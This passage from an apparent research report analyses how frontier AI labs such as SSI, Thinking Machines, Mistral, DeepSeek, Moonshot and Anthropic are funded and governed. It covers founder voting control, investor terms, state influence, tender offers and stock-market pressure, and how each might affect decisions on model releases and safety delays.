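| SSI | July 2026 | $5 billion, according to press reports | Not disclosed | Nvidia |
| Thinking Machines | Mid-2025 | About $2 billion | $12 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (lead), Accel, Conviction, Nvidia, AMD |
| Thinking Machines | March 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nvidia |
| Thinking Machines | In talks, autumn 2026 | $5–6 billion | At least $45 billion | Accel (lead), Nvidia |

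It is unclear how much SSI has raised. The two rounds before July 2026 add up to $3 billion, but 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites the data company PitchBook for a total of $7 billion before Nvidia's latest investment. Either SSI raised $4 billion without announcing it, or PitchBook's figure is wrong.

Venture funds led the early rounds, but Nvidia has become the largest known source of new money at both labs. Its $5 billion would be more than 40% of everything SSI has raised, even using PitchBook's higher total. In March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a "significant investment" from Nvidia and a plan to use at least 1 gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation systems.

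Nvidia would also supply about half of the round that Thinking Machines was discussing in the autumn, according to Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026). The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first reported a round of at least $1 billion, then revised the figure to between $5 billion and $6 billion. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed its own investors. The lab was still preparing the round on 6 November, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

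### How Murati's vote works

The Information found a term in documents that potential investors received before Thinking Machines' 2025 round closed. It would give Mira Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined. Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines* reported the same arrangement when the deal was done. Thinking Machines has declined to comment on it.

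On a board of five, Murati would have five votes and the other four directors would have one each, so she would win even if they all opposed her. If investors gained two more seats, she would have seven votes to the others' six. By contrast, the second vote of Anthropic's chief executive could only break a tie.

In *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), the venture investor Greg Sands explains the purpose of Murati's terms. Investors gain board seats as a company raises more rounds, and may eventually outnumber the founders and independent directors. Under Murati's terms, extra seats give investors no more power. Murati could also choose not to vote, which would leave a decision to the other directors.

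The vote covers decisions such as whether to accept a takeover offer, dismiss executives or approve their pay, according to The Information, whose legal sources called this level of control unprecedented. As chief executive, Murati would normally decide on releases anyway. The board's main recourse against a release it disliked would be to dismiss her, but she could outvote it unless the terms bar her from voting on her own job, which is not known.

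The founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 votes each, so a team with just 1% of the shares would outvote all other shareholders, 100 to 99. This protects Murati from shareholders who might want to replace her as a director, as long as the team supports her.

If Murati held 20 of every 100 shares, the rest of the founding team held 20, and investors and others held 60, she would cast 2,000 votes, her colleagues 2,000 and everyone else 60. If all her colleagues voted against her, those 60 votes would decide the result. It is unclear whether founders who leave keep their extra votes. If they do, people who now work for OpenAI or Meta may still have votes at Thinking Machines.

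Even if a founder controlled the board, investors would keep any veto they hold as shareholders. For example, Andreessen Horowitz could still block a sale of the company if it negotiated the usual protective provisions. It is unclear from the reported terms whether it did.

### Why investors accepted so little

Some funds did turn Murati down. Maginative reports that they objected to a pitch with no information about products or financial plans.

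Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures told Garfinkle how others could justify the deal. If the lab failed, a company such as Microsoft would probably pay $1 billion or $2 billion for its team, and investors could recover their money through their liquidation preference. If it succeeded, they would own part of the next Google. The 2025 investors put in $2 billion for about a sixth of the company. If it sold for $2 billion, a standard preference would give them the whole price instead of the roughly $333 million they would get from their stake alone.

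SSI's investors could reason the same way, even without a product or a timetable. They could also profit on paper if later investors accepted a higher valuation. If the $5 billion valuation of 2024 included the new money, the first $1 billion bought 20% of SSI. After dilution in the 2025 round, that stake was worth about $6 billion, although SSI had not sold any products or services.

Investors may also have felt they were giving up little. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings told Garfinkle that these terms sometimes just formalize the control a founder already has. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures still thought most investors would refuse such terms, because a founder who can win every vote makes the other directors irrelevant to major decisions.

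### What SSI has promised, and what it has not disclosed

Sutskever is SSI's chief executive, and another co-founder, Daniel Levy, is its president. SSI has not announced who sits on its board, whether the founders' shares carry extra votes, which decisions need investors' consent, or what rights Nvidia received. Sutskever's refusal to sell the company to Meta in 2025 is the best clue to how much power investors have. They either could not force a sale or did not want one, and they had good reason to wait because the valuation was rising fast.

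SSI has not published rules that limit investors' power, but it promises on its website that its work is "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It calls itself a "straight-shot" lab, meaning that it aims directly at safe superintelligence without a series of commercial products along the way.

SSI seems to have kept the promise for its first two years. In July 2026 it had no revenue and did not plan to sell AI products in the near future, according to 智东西. It could therefore spend longer on a safety problem without losing customers.

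But a lab without sales depends on investors' money, and it has little except research results to show them. Nvidia invested in SSI after a rare look at its secret research, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. The industry's model contract lets a company withhold such material even from its shareholders, but SSI showed it to a supplier that also invests in its competitors. A lab may have to impress new investors less often than it would have to please customers, but visible gains in capability impress investors more readily than slow work on safety does.

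The Nvidia deal could also bring the next funding round closer. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months. If a lab spent $200 million a year on computing, $5 billion would last 25 years, but only two and a half if the bill also grew tenfold.

SSI had relied mainly on TPU chips from Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is also a shareholder. It now has access to Nvidia's chips as well, which at least makes it less exposed to pressure from either company.

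The promise may soon become harder to keep. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, August 2026) reported that SSI might be close to showing its first product. *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026) describes the product as an attempt to overcome the memory limits of existing models and let them adapt to each user in real time. Such a product would compete directly with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. SSI could have a safety reason to launch it, since wide use exposes faults that a small team would miss. But it would then face pressure from customers and a launch schedule, which it set out to avoid.

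### Founders cannot outvote a resignation

In August 2025, Meta approached more than a dozen researchers at Thinking Machines. It reportedly offered one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, $1.5 billion over several years, according to Contrary Research. That is three quarters of what the lab had raised. Everyone refused at first, but Tulloch later accepted.

OpenAI further damaged Thinking Machines in January 2026 by rehiring several of its key employees. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that they included the co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz. Five people left Thinking Machines that week, four of them for OpenAI, according to The Decoder.

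About 13 members of Thinking Machines' founding team have left, including three of the six co-founders, according to a Business Insider report cited by The American Bazaar. These departures are probably the basis for reports that the lab has lost a third of its team. Overall, the lab has grown from fewer than 40 people to more than 150, but the new recruits may not replace the researchers whose reputations attracted the money.

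The departures came at a bad time for fundraising. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars* had described the lab's attempt to raise money at a valuation of at least $50 billion. Investors grew uneasy after the January resignations, and by September the lab was discussing a valuation of $40 billion, excluding the new investment. The departures may explain only part of the fall, and $40 billion was still more than three times the 2025 valuation. At $40 billion, an investment of $5 billion to $6 billion would buy between 11% and 13% of the company.

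They also weaken Butler's case for investing. He assumed that a large company would have to buy the lab to get its team, which would return the investors' money. Meta and OpenAI hired people one by one and paid the investors nothing. Similarly, Meta tried and failed to buy SSI, then hired its co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, in mid-2025.

A founder who keeps losing staff will probably have to offer investors better terms. Garfinkle notes that founders must keep earning this kind of control, because later investors can demand ordinary governance if the company disappoints. It is not known whether Accel or Nvidia has asked Murati to give up any votes. Nvidia may not need votes to influence the lab, since a delay in delivering its chips would affect the lab's next models whatever the board decided.

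Researchers could use the same power for safety by threatening to resign over a reckless release, but Business Insider's account points mainly to pay, with some offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Is a lab safer when its founder cannot be overruled?

The case for founder control is that it lets a cautious founder hold back a model without fear of dismissal. Sutskever was among those at OpenAI who believed the company was neglecting safety in favour of commercial products. If Broughman and Wansley are right that founders are often more cautious than their venture investors, giving founders more control should on average lead to fewer reckless decisions.

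Neither lab has yet provided a public test of this. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and admitted that the model was not the best available. Such a release is hard to undo, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them. Directors chosen by investors could not have blocked it if Murati favoured it, but there is no sign that they wanted to. The release suited Nvidia, which had agreed in March to help widen access to open models.

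The main objection to founder control is that a reckless founder with a permanent majority can ignore investors who urge caution as easily as those who urge speed. Theranos, a blood-testing company, gave its insiders 100 votes per share. Lee's *Inside Private Tech Voting Structures* observed that this might shield its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from investors as doubts grew about the company's technology. Holmes was later convicted of defrauding investors.

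Control is more concentrated at Thinking Machines than at Anthropic, where seven founders and a trust share it. Murati's position is closer to Musk's at SpaceX. Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, but Murati can outvote any director who thinks she has neglected its public purpose.

Both founders were at OpenAI when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Sutskever was one of the four directors, out of six, who voted for the dismissal, and Murati briefly took Altman's place. Under Murati's voting terms, Altman would have had six votes to their four.

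## Who funds the frontier labs of Europe and China?

Manufacturers led Mistral's last two funding rounds. ASML, a Dutch company that builds chip-making machines, led the 2025 round and got a seat on a committee that advises Mistral on strategy. Samsung led the 2026 round. In China, almost all of DeepSeek's outside investors gave up their votes. The Chinese state owns small stakes in some labs, but its power over model releases comes from regulation.

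### Mistral's move from venture funds to manufacturers

The existing shareholders who joined Mistral's 2025 round were mostly venture funds, including the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. Nvidia and Bpifrance, France's state investment bank, also took part. ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder, according to École Polytechnique, where two of Mistral's founders studied. The details of the 2026 round come from Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

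| | Series C, 2025 | Series D, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation with the new money | €11.7 billion | More than €21 billion |
| Lead investor | ASML | Samsung |
| Lead investor's payment | €1.3 billion | Perhaps €1 billion |
| Share of Mistral this bought | 11% | Just under 5% |
| Public investors named | Bpifrance | Bpifrance, Luxembourg, the Scaleup Europe Fund |

Samsung's payment is less certain than the other figures, because Telecompaper's *Mistral raises record EUR 3 bln in Samsung-led funding round* attributes it to rumours from the summer. The round raised €3 billion in exchange for about 14% of Mistral. ASML took part, but Mistral did not publish the amount. ASML would have needed to invest about €330 million to keep its 11% stake, which would have fallen to about 9.5% if it had invested nothing.

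Mistral's funding has become more industrial but only somewhat more European. Samsung is South Korean, and the American firms BlackRock and PSG Equity joined the 2026 round along with Mistral's earlier American backers. Microsoft is not among the investors Mistral named.

Public money has become more important. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led Mistral's round, belongs to the European Commission. The Commission also enforces the European Union's AI Act, so it regulates a company its own fund partly owns. The investment firm EQT manages the fund, which partly separates the two roles.

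### What ASML's seat allows

ASML's investment came with a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, which ASML gave to its finance chief, Roger Dassen. ASML describes the seat as "an advisory role in Mistral AI's future strategy and technology decisions."

As an adviser, Dassen cannot block a model, but he may hear about a plan early enough to object. Amazon and Google have no comparable seat at Anthropic, although each owns a larger percentage of the company than ASML bought of Mistral. ASML's advice should also carry some weight because ASML is Mistral's largest shareholder and a prominent customer. As a finance chief, Dassen is better placed to question a new model's cost than its safety test results, though he could ask ASML's engineers for help.

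ASML plans to use Mistral's models across its products. Its customers would complain if a faulty model disrupted a chip factory, so ASML has a practical reason to want careful testing. This interest covers reliability in industrial work but not every danger, since a model that works reliably in ASML's products could still help someone write malware.

### Speed, independence or safety?

Mistral's backers have said more about speed and independence than about safety. ASML expects its partnership with Mistral to help both companies "innovate faster together". Mistral presents its funding as support for customers who want to use AI without "surrendering control over the infrastructure and intelligence loop". When it announced the 2026 round, it did not mention safety, but it did promise customers systems they can control and audit.

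Mistral offers independence partly through open weights, so independence matters to release decisions. A company that holds a model's weights can run the model on its own computers, and no supplier can raise the price or switch it off. But as with Thinking Machines' Inkling, nobody can take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Suppose Mistral's tests showed that a new model was unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Mistral could keep the weights private and offer the model only through its own service, where it could watch for misuse. But its customers would then depend on Mistral in a way they had hoped to avoid, and its public investors would be funding a product much like those of the American labs. Those investors might therefore prefer an open release or a weaker model. Mistral's investors are not publicly known to have faced this choice.

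Investors who want independence could also be more patient. A government that wants a European supplier for decades would lose little from a three-month delay, but it could lose a lot if a scandal drove customers back to American models.

### Four ways to pay for a Chinese lab

The values below come from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) for DeepSeek, China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) for Moonshot and Zhipu, and Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) for MiniMax.

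| Lab | Main source of money | Value |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder and his hedge fund; outside investors since June 2026 | $91.7 billion, November 2026 |
| Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models | Technology companies and venture funds | $50 billion, September 2026 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Shareholders on the Hong Kong stock exchange | $66 billion, September 2026 |
| MiniMax | Shareholders on the Hong Kong stock exchange | $17.7 billion, June 2026 |
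| Labs inside Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent | The parent company | No separate value |

A lab inside a large company has no investors of its own. The parent's managers decide how much to spend and when to release a model, and outside shareholders can put pressure only on the parent. Since the parent earns most of its money from other businesses, a delayed model affects its finances less than it would those of a lab that sells only models.

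The four patterns overlap because the large technology companies also invest in independent labs. Tencent holds shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Alibaba holds shares in Moonshot. Both companies can profit from a competitor's success, as Google can from Anthropic's.

### DeepSeek's investors without votes

Until June 2026, DeepSeek had no outside investors. High-Flyer, a hedge fund also founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had paid for everything, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). DeepSeek then raised money twice in five months. The investor figures come mainly from 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

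| | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation with the new money | About 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Monolith, a venture firm | 3 billion yuan | 7.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |

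Liang personally put about 20 billion yuan, roughly $3 billion, into the June round. Jiang notes that many observers had expected a state chip-industry fund to lead it. Liang led the round himself, which kept a large state investor from taking that role.

The June investors also accepted unusually weak terms. All but one had to put their money into an entity that Liang controlled, give up their voting rights and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that supplied about 1 billion yuan.

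According to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), investors in the autumn round have no votes either. They own shares in a partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. Liang's company cut its share of the partnership from 83.33% to 0.0001%. The managing partner of a Chinese limited partnership runs the business however little it owns, which is presumably why Liang's company kept such a small stake.

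Tencent has paid 20 billion yuan in all. At the two valuations, that would have bought a non-voting stake of about 3.7% in DeepSeek after dilution. All outside investors together would own about 24%, so Liang could probably outvote them even if they had ordinary voting shares. Liang has more protection from investors than the founders of Anthropic, whose outside shareholders vote on some directors.

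According to Jiang, Liang told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and was not interested in anything else. His statement warned investors not to expect quick products. It also gives anyone who wants DeepSeek to slow down little reason to expect that it will.

Investors had little bargaining power in the autumn either. Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan and then doubled its target because investor demand was so strong. The Information's sources instead attributed the increase to the rising price of Nvidia's best chips and fears of an AI bubble. Both explanations could be true, since DeepSeek may have wanted a larger reserve and found that it could easily get one.

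The June terms still give investors a reason to press for a stock market listing, which would end the five-year lock-up early. DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare one in Shanghai, 郑 reports. A Citic entity supplied nearly 8% of the autumn money, so Citic could gain from a listing as both an adviser and an investor. A listing would also bring in shareholders who had not agreed to Liang's terms. According to Yicai Global, DeepSeek already faces pressure to produce commercial results that match its valuation.

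### Moonshot's investors and its rush to list

Moonshot's shareholders include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firms IDG Capital and HSG. In May 2026, it raised more than $2 billion from investors including the delivery company Meituan, state-owned China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE, according to China Money Network.

In July, Moonshot sent its investors a shareholder resolution asking them to approve a Hong Kong listing, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Shareholders therefore had a formal say in at least this decision, but the request doesn't show whether they could have blocked a model's release.

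Fundraising can closely follow a model release. Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in mid-July. It then closed a $3.5 billion round, after first seeking $1 billion to $2 billion, and published K3's weights on 27 July, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). The round valued Moonshot at $35 billion (the title's figure is in Singapore dollars), and the company immediately began seeking more money at a $50 billion valuation.

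Moonshot's managers could reasonably conclude that a strong open model brings in money. Raising $3.5 billion at the July valuation diluted existing shareholders by 10%. Had the launch gone badly and the valuation halved, raising the same amount would have diluted them by 20%. This gives managers a reason to release strong models even if investors don't ask them to. But Moonshot had already planned to list before K3 came out, and no public evidence suggests that investors set the launch date.

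Moonshot applied confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in early September, hoping to raise about $3 billion. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes the company's interest in also listing in Shanghai to its need for cash and the long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. Moonshot's annualized revenue was only $300 million in June, and demand for K3 had strained its computing capacity. In this position, Moonshot would find it harder than DeepSeek to ignore investors who wanted faster growth.

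Moonshot has also discussed sharing revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google if they host Kimi for their customers. Such deals would ease Moonshot's shortage of computing power. They would also give the American companies a reason to want new Kimi models even if they owned no Moonshot shares, much as Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue gives it a reason to want new OpenAI models.

### What listing changed at Zhipu and MiniMax

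Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, so outsiders can follow their revenue and spending in public accounts, but stock exchange rules do not generally require a lab to publish its safety test results. Most of what is known about DeepSeek's finances comes from company registration records and leaks.

A listed lab's share price also shows how investors rate its prospects each trading day. Zhipu's market value fell about 31%, from $95 billion in mid-June to $66 billion by early September. During that period, Moonshot launched K3, which set off a sell-off in technology shares. The launch may have contributed to Zhipu's fall, though many other things also affect share prices.

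Managers who see their company lose $29 billion of its value in under three months may feel pressure to respond quickly to a competitor's model. Investors can lose confidence in a private lab too, but the lab sees the effect on its valuation only when it next raises money, which gives it some freedom to finish a long project. Moonshot had less of this freedom because it was raising money almost continuously.

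MiniMax has not given up open models since listing on the stock market. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by late October, MiniMax and DeepSeek had both completed an official registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. MiniMax's registration suggests that its managers still see a business case for openness, even though a listed lab may have an incentive to keep its best weights private so that customers have to pay for access. The registration does not guarantee that MiniMax will publish its most capable models.

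### American and Chinese limits on investment

American rules have restricted investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025. In October 2026, the US Treasury moved to widen its curbs on AI, chip and biotechnology deals in China and Russia (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the aim was to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies".

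Almost all the investors named in DeepSeek's two rounds are Chinese companies, state bodies and venture firms, and none is an American fund. DeepSeek had never had American shareholders, so the rules did not drive any out, but they probably narrowed its choices when it needed more than 150 billion yuan within a few months. Moonshot's backer HSG used to be Sequoia Capital China and now operates separately from the American firm, which is a sign of the wider split between the two countries' investors.

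*Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the United States had restricted chips more tightly than capital. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank were helping Moonshot prepare its listing, even though a White House official had accused the company of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. A Hong Kong listing can bring in foreign money that a private round could not, because the 2025 rules exempted publicly traded shares. The October move could reduce that difference, depending on how the Treasury treats new listings.

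China has also made cross-border deals harder. Since 1 June 2026, its authorities have had broader powers to review movements of capital, technology and staff out of the country, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). They had already blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that Moonshot had to unwind its overseas holding company before it could apply to list. Foreign funds often invest in Chinese start-ups through such companies, so Moonshot's ownership will probably become more Chinese over time as a result.

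If foreign investors leave, the labs have to raise the money in China, where the state is one of the largest investors. American limits may thus increase the Chinese state's share of the labs. The jump in state money at DeepSeek fits this pattern, but the second round was twice as large, and DeepSeek might have needed state institutions to fill it even without the American limits.

### The Chinese state as shareholder and regulator

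The Chinese state can buy influence in a lab or simply use its legal powers.

| Route | Example | Does the state need shares? |
|---|---|---|
| National investment fund | The AI fund invested about 1 billion yuan in each DeepSeek round | Yes |
| State-owned companies | China Mobile invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot | Yes |
| Rules on company structure | Moonshot gave up its overseas holding company | No |
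| Review of foreign takeovers | The authorities stopped Meta from buying Manus | No |
| Registration of open models | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered before releasing models for overseas use | No |

State money comes from several kinds of investors. Government guidance funds invest public money, often alongside private investors, in industries that officials want to develop. Local governments run similar funds and usually want companies to bring jobs and offices to their area. State-owned telecoms companies, banks and insurers also invest, and many want both a financial return and good relations with the government. A city fund and China Mobile may therefore want different things from the same lab.

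State bodies have also taken "golden shares" in some Chinese internet companies. These stakes are often only about 1%, but they come with a board seat or a say over certain decisions. The reports on DeepSeek's funding do not mention a golden share.

On the reported figures, state investors would own just under 5% of DeepSeek, mostly without voting rights. The national AI fund's direct investment in June does carry votes, but it would now be about 0.2% of the company, too little to outvote Liang. The fund's exemption from the usual terms may matter more than the size of its stake, because it suggests that Liang could not or did not want to impose those terms on a national fund.

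The state's regulatory power is much greater. In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, the controls would cover transfers of the underlying technology, such as running a Chinese model on servers overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a paid connection.

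Published weights let anyone in the world do that. If DeepSeek wanted to publish a new model and officials objected, Liang's control of the shareholder vote would not help him. The state could apply the same rule to MiniMax, Moonshot or a lab inside Alibaba, regardless of how many shares it held in them. DeepSeek could still sell online access to the model, so officials would have changed how it released the model without preventing the release.

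Officials who can delay an open release have a chance to prevent a mistake that nobody could later undo. But the proposed controls concern where Chinese technology goes, so officials could block a safe model because Beijing wants to keep it at home, or approve a dangerous one because they think its spread would help Chinese industry. The two labs known to have gone through registration both completed it, so there is no public case yet of the process stopping a model.

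## What pressure comes from late-stage funds, employee share sales and the stock market?

The venture and crossover funds that lead late rounds own too little of OpenAI or Anthropic to direct either company. A rising share price may matter more, because it gives a lab's employees a financial reason to dislike delays. Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market suggest that investors will tolerate a short delay. Its shares rose about 16% on 30 November 2026, the day it postponed training its next model, although other news may explain the rise.

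### What late-stage funds want

Thrive Capital has led a late round at OpenAI, and ICONIQ and the crossover funds Coatue, Altimeter and Dragoneer have led rounds at Anthropic. Investors in Anthropic's Series H, in May 2026, paid too high a price to make the very large gains venture funds usually look for. To return 40 times their money, Anthropic would have to be worth almost $39 trillion. They could still do well quickly, since on the widest share count, a Series H share was worth about 45% more at the listing price six months later.

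A late investor has less to gain from a gamble than an early one, and more to lose from a setback. A fall of about 31% from the listing price would wipe out the Series H investors' profit. After the same fall, a fund that bought at the Series E price in early 2025 would still hold shares worth roughly 12 times what it paid. The argument that venture funds favour long shots applies less to late-stage funds, which are more likely to worry about a safety scandal, a delayed model or anything else that lowers the price shortly before they sell.

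### What a stake of about 1% can get

The $50 billion of new commitments in Series H bought about 5.2% of Anthropic. The four lead investors shared the round with more than 20 other investors that Anthropic named. Even if the four had supplied all the new money in equal parts, each would own only about 1.3%.

A fund with 1% of Anthropic would have had to pay $650 million to use the usual right to keep its percentage through Series H. A fund that expects the price to keep rising will want this right, and may want more shares than the right guarantees. Wanting more gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company's managers, who decide how much extra each investor can buy.

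Lead investors can also usually get a meeting with senior executives, but companies don't have to follow their advice. Before Anthropic listed, one shareholder reportedly suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion than the $1.5 trillion the company wanted, according to Deutscher. Anthropic kept to its plan. It sold the shares at $83, above its own price range of $70 to $78, according to Cape Fear Advisors. There is no similar public account of a late-stage fund advising Anthropic on a release.

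### Why some funds own rival labs

*OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024) reports that most venture investors avoid backing direct competitors, partly to protect their reputations, but late-stage investors tend to back several. A fund that cannot tell which lab will win can buy a small stake in each, and several funds now do this.

| Fund | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other frontier labs |
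|---|---|---|---|
| Coatue | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sequoia | Yes | Yes | xAI, SSI |
| T. Rowe Price | Yes | Yes | – |
| Fidelity | Yes | Yes | xAI |
| D. E. Shaw Ventures | Yes | Yes | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes | – | xAI, SSI, Thinking Machines, Mistral |

OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 round not to fund Anthropic, xAI, SSI and the AI application companies Perplexity and Glean. Hu and colleagues reported that the request was not legally binding and did not cover existing investments.

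In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk accused it of "extracting promises from investors not to fund" its rivals (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman replied in a sworn declaration that he had never told investors they would be shut out of OpenAI if they also backed xAI (Foretek, 2025, *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'*). An earlier message, attributed to Altman in techyes' round-up of trial exhibits, *Highlights musk v altman openai*, suggested that OpenAI had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to fund competitors. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have asked for a promise without making it a condition of investing.

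Despite the request, OpenAI and Anthropic still share investors. Coatue helped lead Anthropic's Series G and then OpenAI's November 2026 round. By then OpenAI was in a weaker position than in 2024 and could hardly reject a fund for owning Anthropic shares.

A lab can use access to confidential information to discourage investors from backing its rivals, which is a stronger tool than a soft promise. According to a press report reposted by OODA Loop, venture firms see sensitive information about the companies they back, so it is contentious for them to back a rival too. A lab can agree to share its plans only with funds that stay out of competing labs. Many crossover funds could accept not seeing those plans, because they can judge a large lab by its revenue. But they would then lack the private information they need to question a release.

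A fund with stakes in several labs, such as MGX, loses less when one of them delays a model. Suppose a fund has $2 billion in each of two equally valuable labs. If one postpones a model and 5% of its value moves to the other, the fund loses nothing overall, while a fund with $2 billion in only the slower lab loses $100 million. The first fund would also lose little from a scandal that only sent customers to the other lab. A disaster that led governments to restrict the whole industry would hurt both holdings, so the fund has some reason to support safety rules that bind every lab. No fund is publicly known to have pressed for such rules for this reason.

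### How a tender offer works

Employees of a private lab cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so labs sometimes organise a sale to investors, called a tender offer. It usually goes as follows:

1. The lab and one or more funds agree on a price, often close to that of the latest funding round.
2. The lab decides who may sell and how much. It might admit only people who have worked there for two years, and let them sell a fifth of their shares.
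3. Employees receive the terms and some financial information. American rules generally require the offer to stay open for at least 20 business days.
4. Each employee chooses how many shares to sell. If they offer more than the funds want to buy, the lab usually reduces every sale in proportion.
5. The funds pay the employees. The lab receives nothing.

The date of such a sale can greatly affect how much the seller receives. OpenAI shares worth $1 million at the October 2024 valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million a year later. Anthropic shares worth $1 million at the Series G valuation in February 2026 would have been worth about $2.4 million by Series H in May. Both figures leave out any shares the labs issued outside their main rounds.

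Some Anthropic employees sold shares privately before the listing, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Existing shareholders could also sell in the listing, but Anthropic says they supplied only about 2% of the shares sold.

### Would employees with shares support a delay?

An employee with $2 million of shares would lose $200,000 if a delay lowered the price by 10%, and could lose more if the delay also postponed the next chance to sell. The possible loss can influence employees even if nobody threatens them. Just before a tender offer, a researcher who thinks a model needs two more months of testing may find fewer colleagues willing to argue for the delay.

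Employees' opinions matter at both labs. Anthropic staff can vote on a contested board seat, and a staff revolt helped bring Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

But selling shares can also make employees more independent. If the same employee had already sold half the shares, the 10% fall would cost $100,000, and the employee would have $1 million before tax to live on after resigning. Staff may therefore be more willing to object at a lab that holds regular tender offers than at one that makes them wait years for a single large payment, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

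One resignation at Anthropic fits neither account neatly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) described a researcher, apparently Jacob Coxon, who quit in September, two months before the listing, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". According to The State of AI, Coxon had joined earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and thought its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Coxon left despite the prospect of a large payment and, after less than a year at the company, had probably sold few if any shares that would have made leaving easier.

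### How the stock market can press Anthropic without votes

The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. Shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price affects the company in several ways.

The pressure affects employees and early investors first, because most of them can sell their shares only in stages. These dates come from the final prospectus, as reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The last column uses the listing price.

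| When holders may sell | Shares released, at most | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading, for employees, former employees and non-founder directors | 315 million | $26 billion |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | $25 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $25 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| Just after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | $141 billion |

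More shares are released after later results. Shareholders therefore have a reason to want good news in the weeks around these dates, and the largest release in the table comes just after Anthropic reports its annual results. Anthropic also considered requiring ordinary employees to sell through preset trading plans, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. An employee who fixes a sale months ahead cannot use inside knowledge of a delay to sell early, but would still receive less money if the delay became public and lowered the price before the sale.

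A lower share price also makes it more expensive to pay employees in shares. A $1 million award takes about 9,400 shares at the 30 November closing price of $106.45, but about 13,500 at the previous week's low of $73.85. Anthropic must then either give employees more of the company or pay them less while competitors try to hire them.

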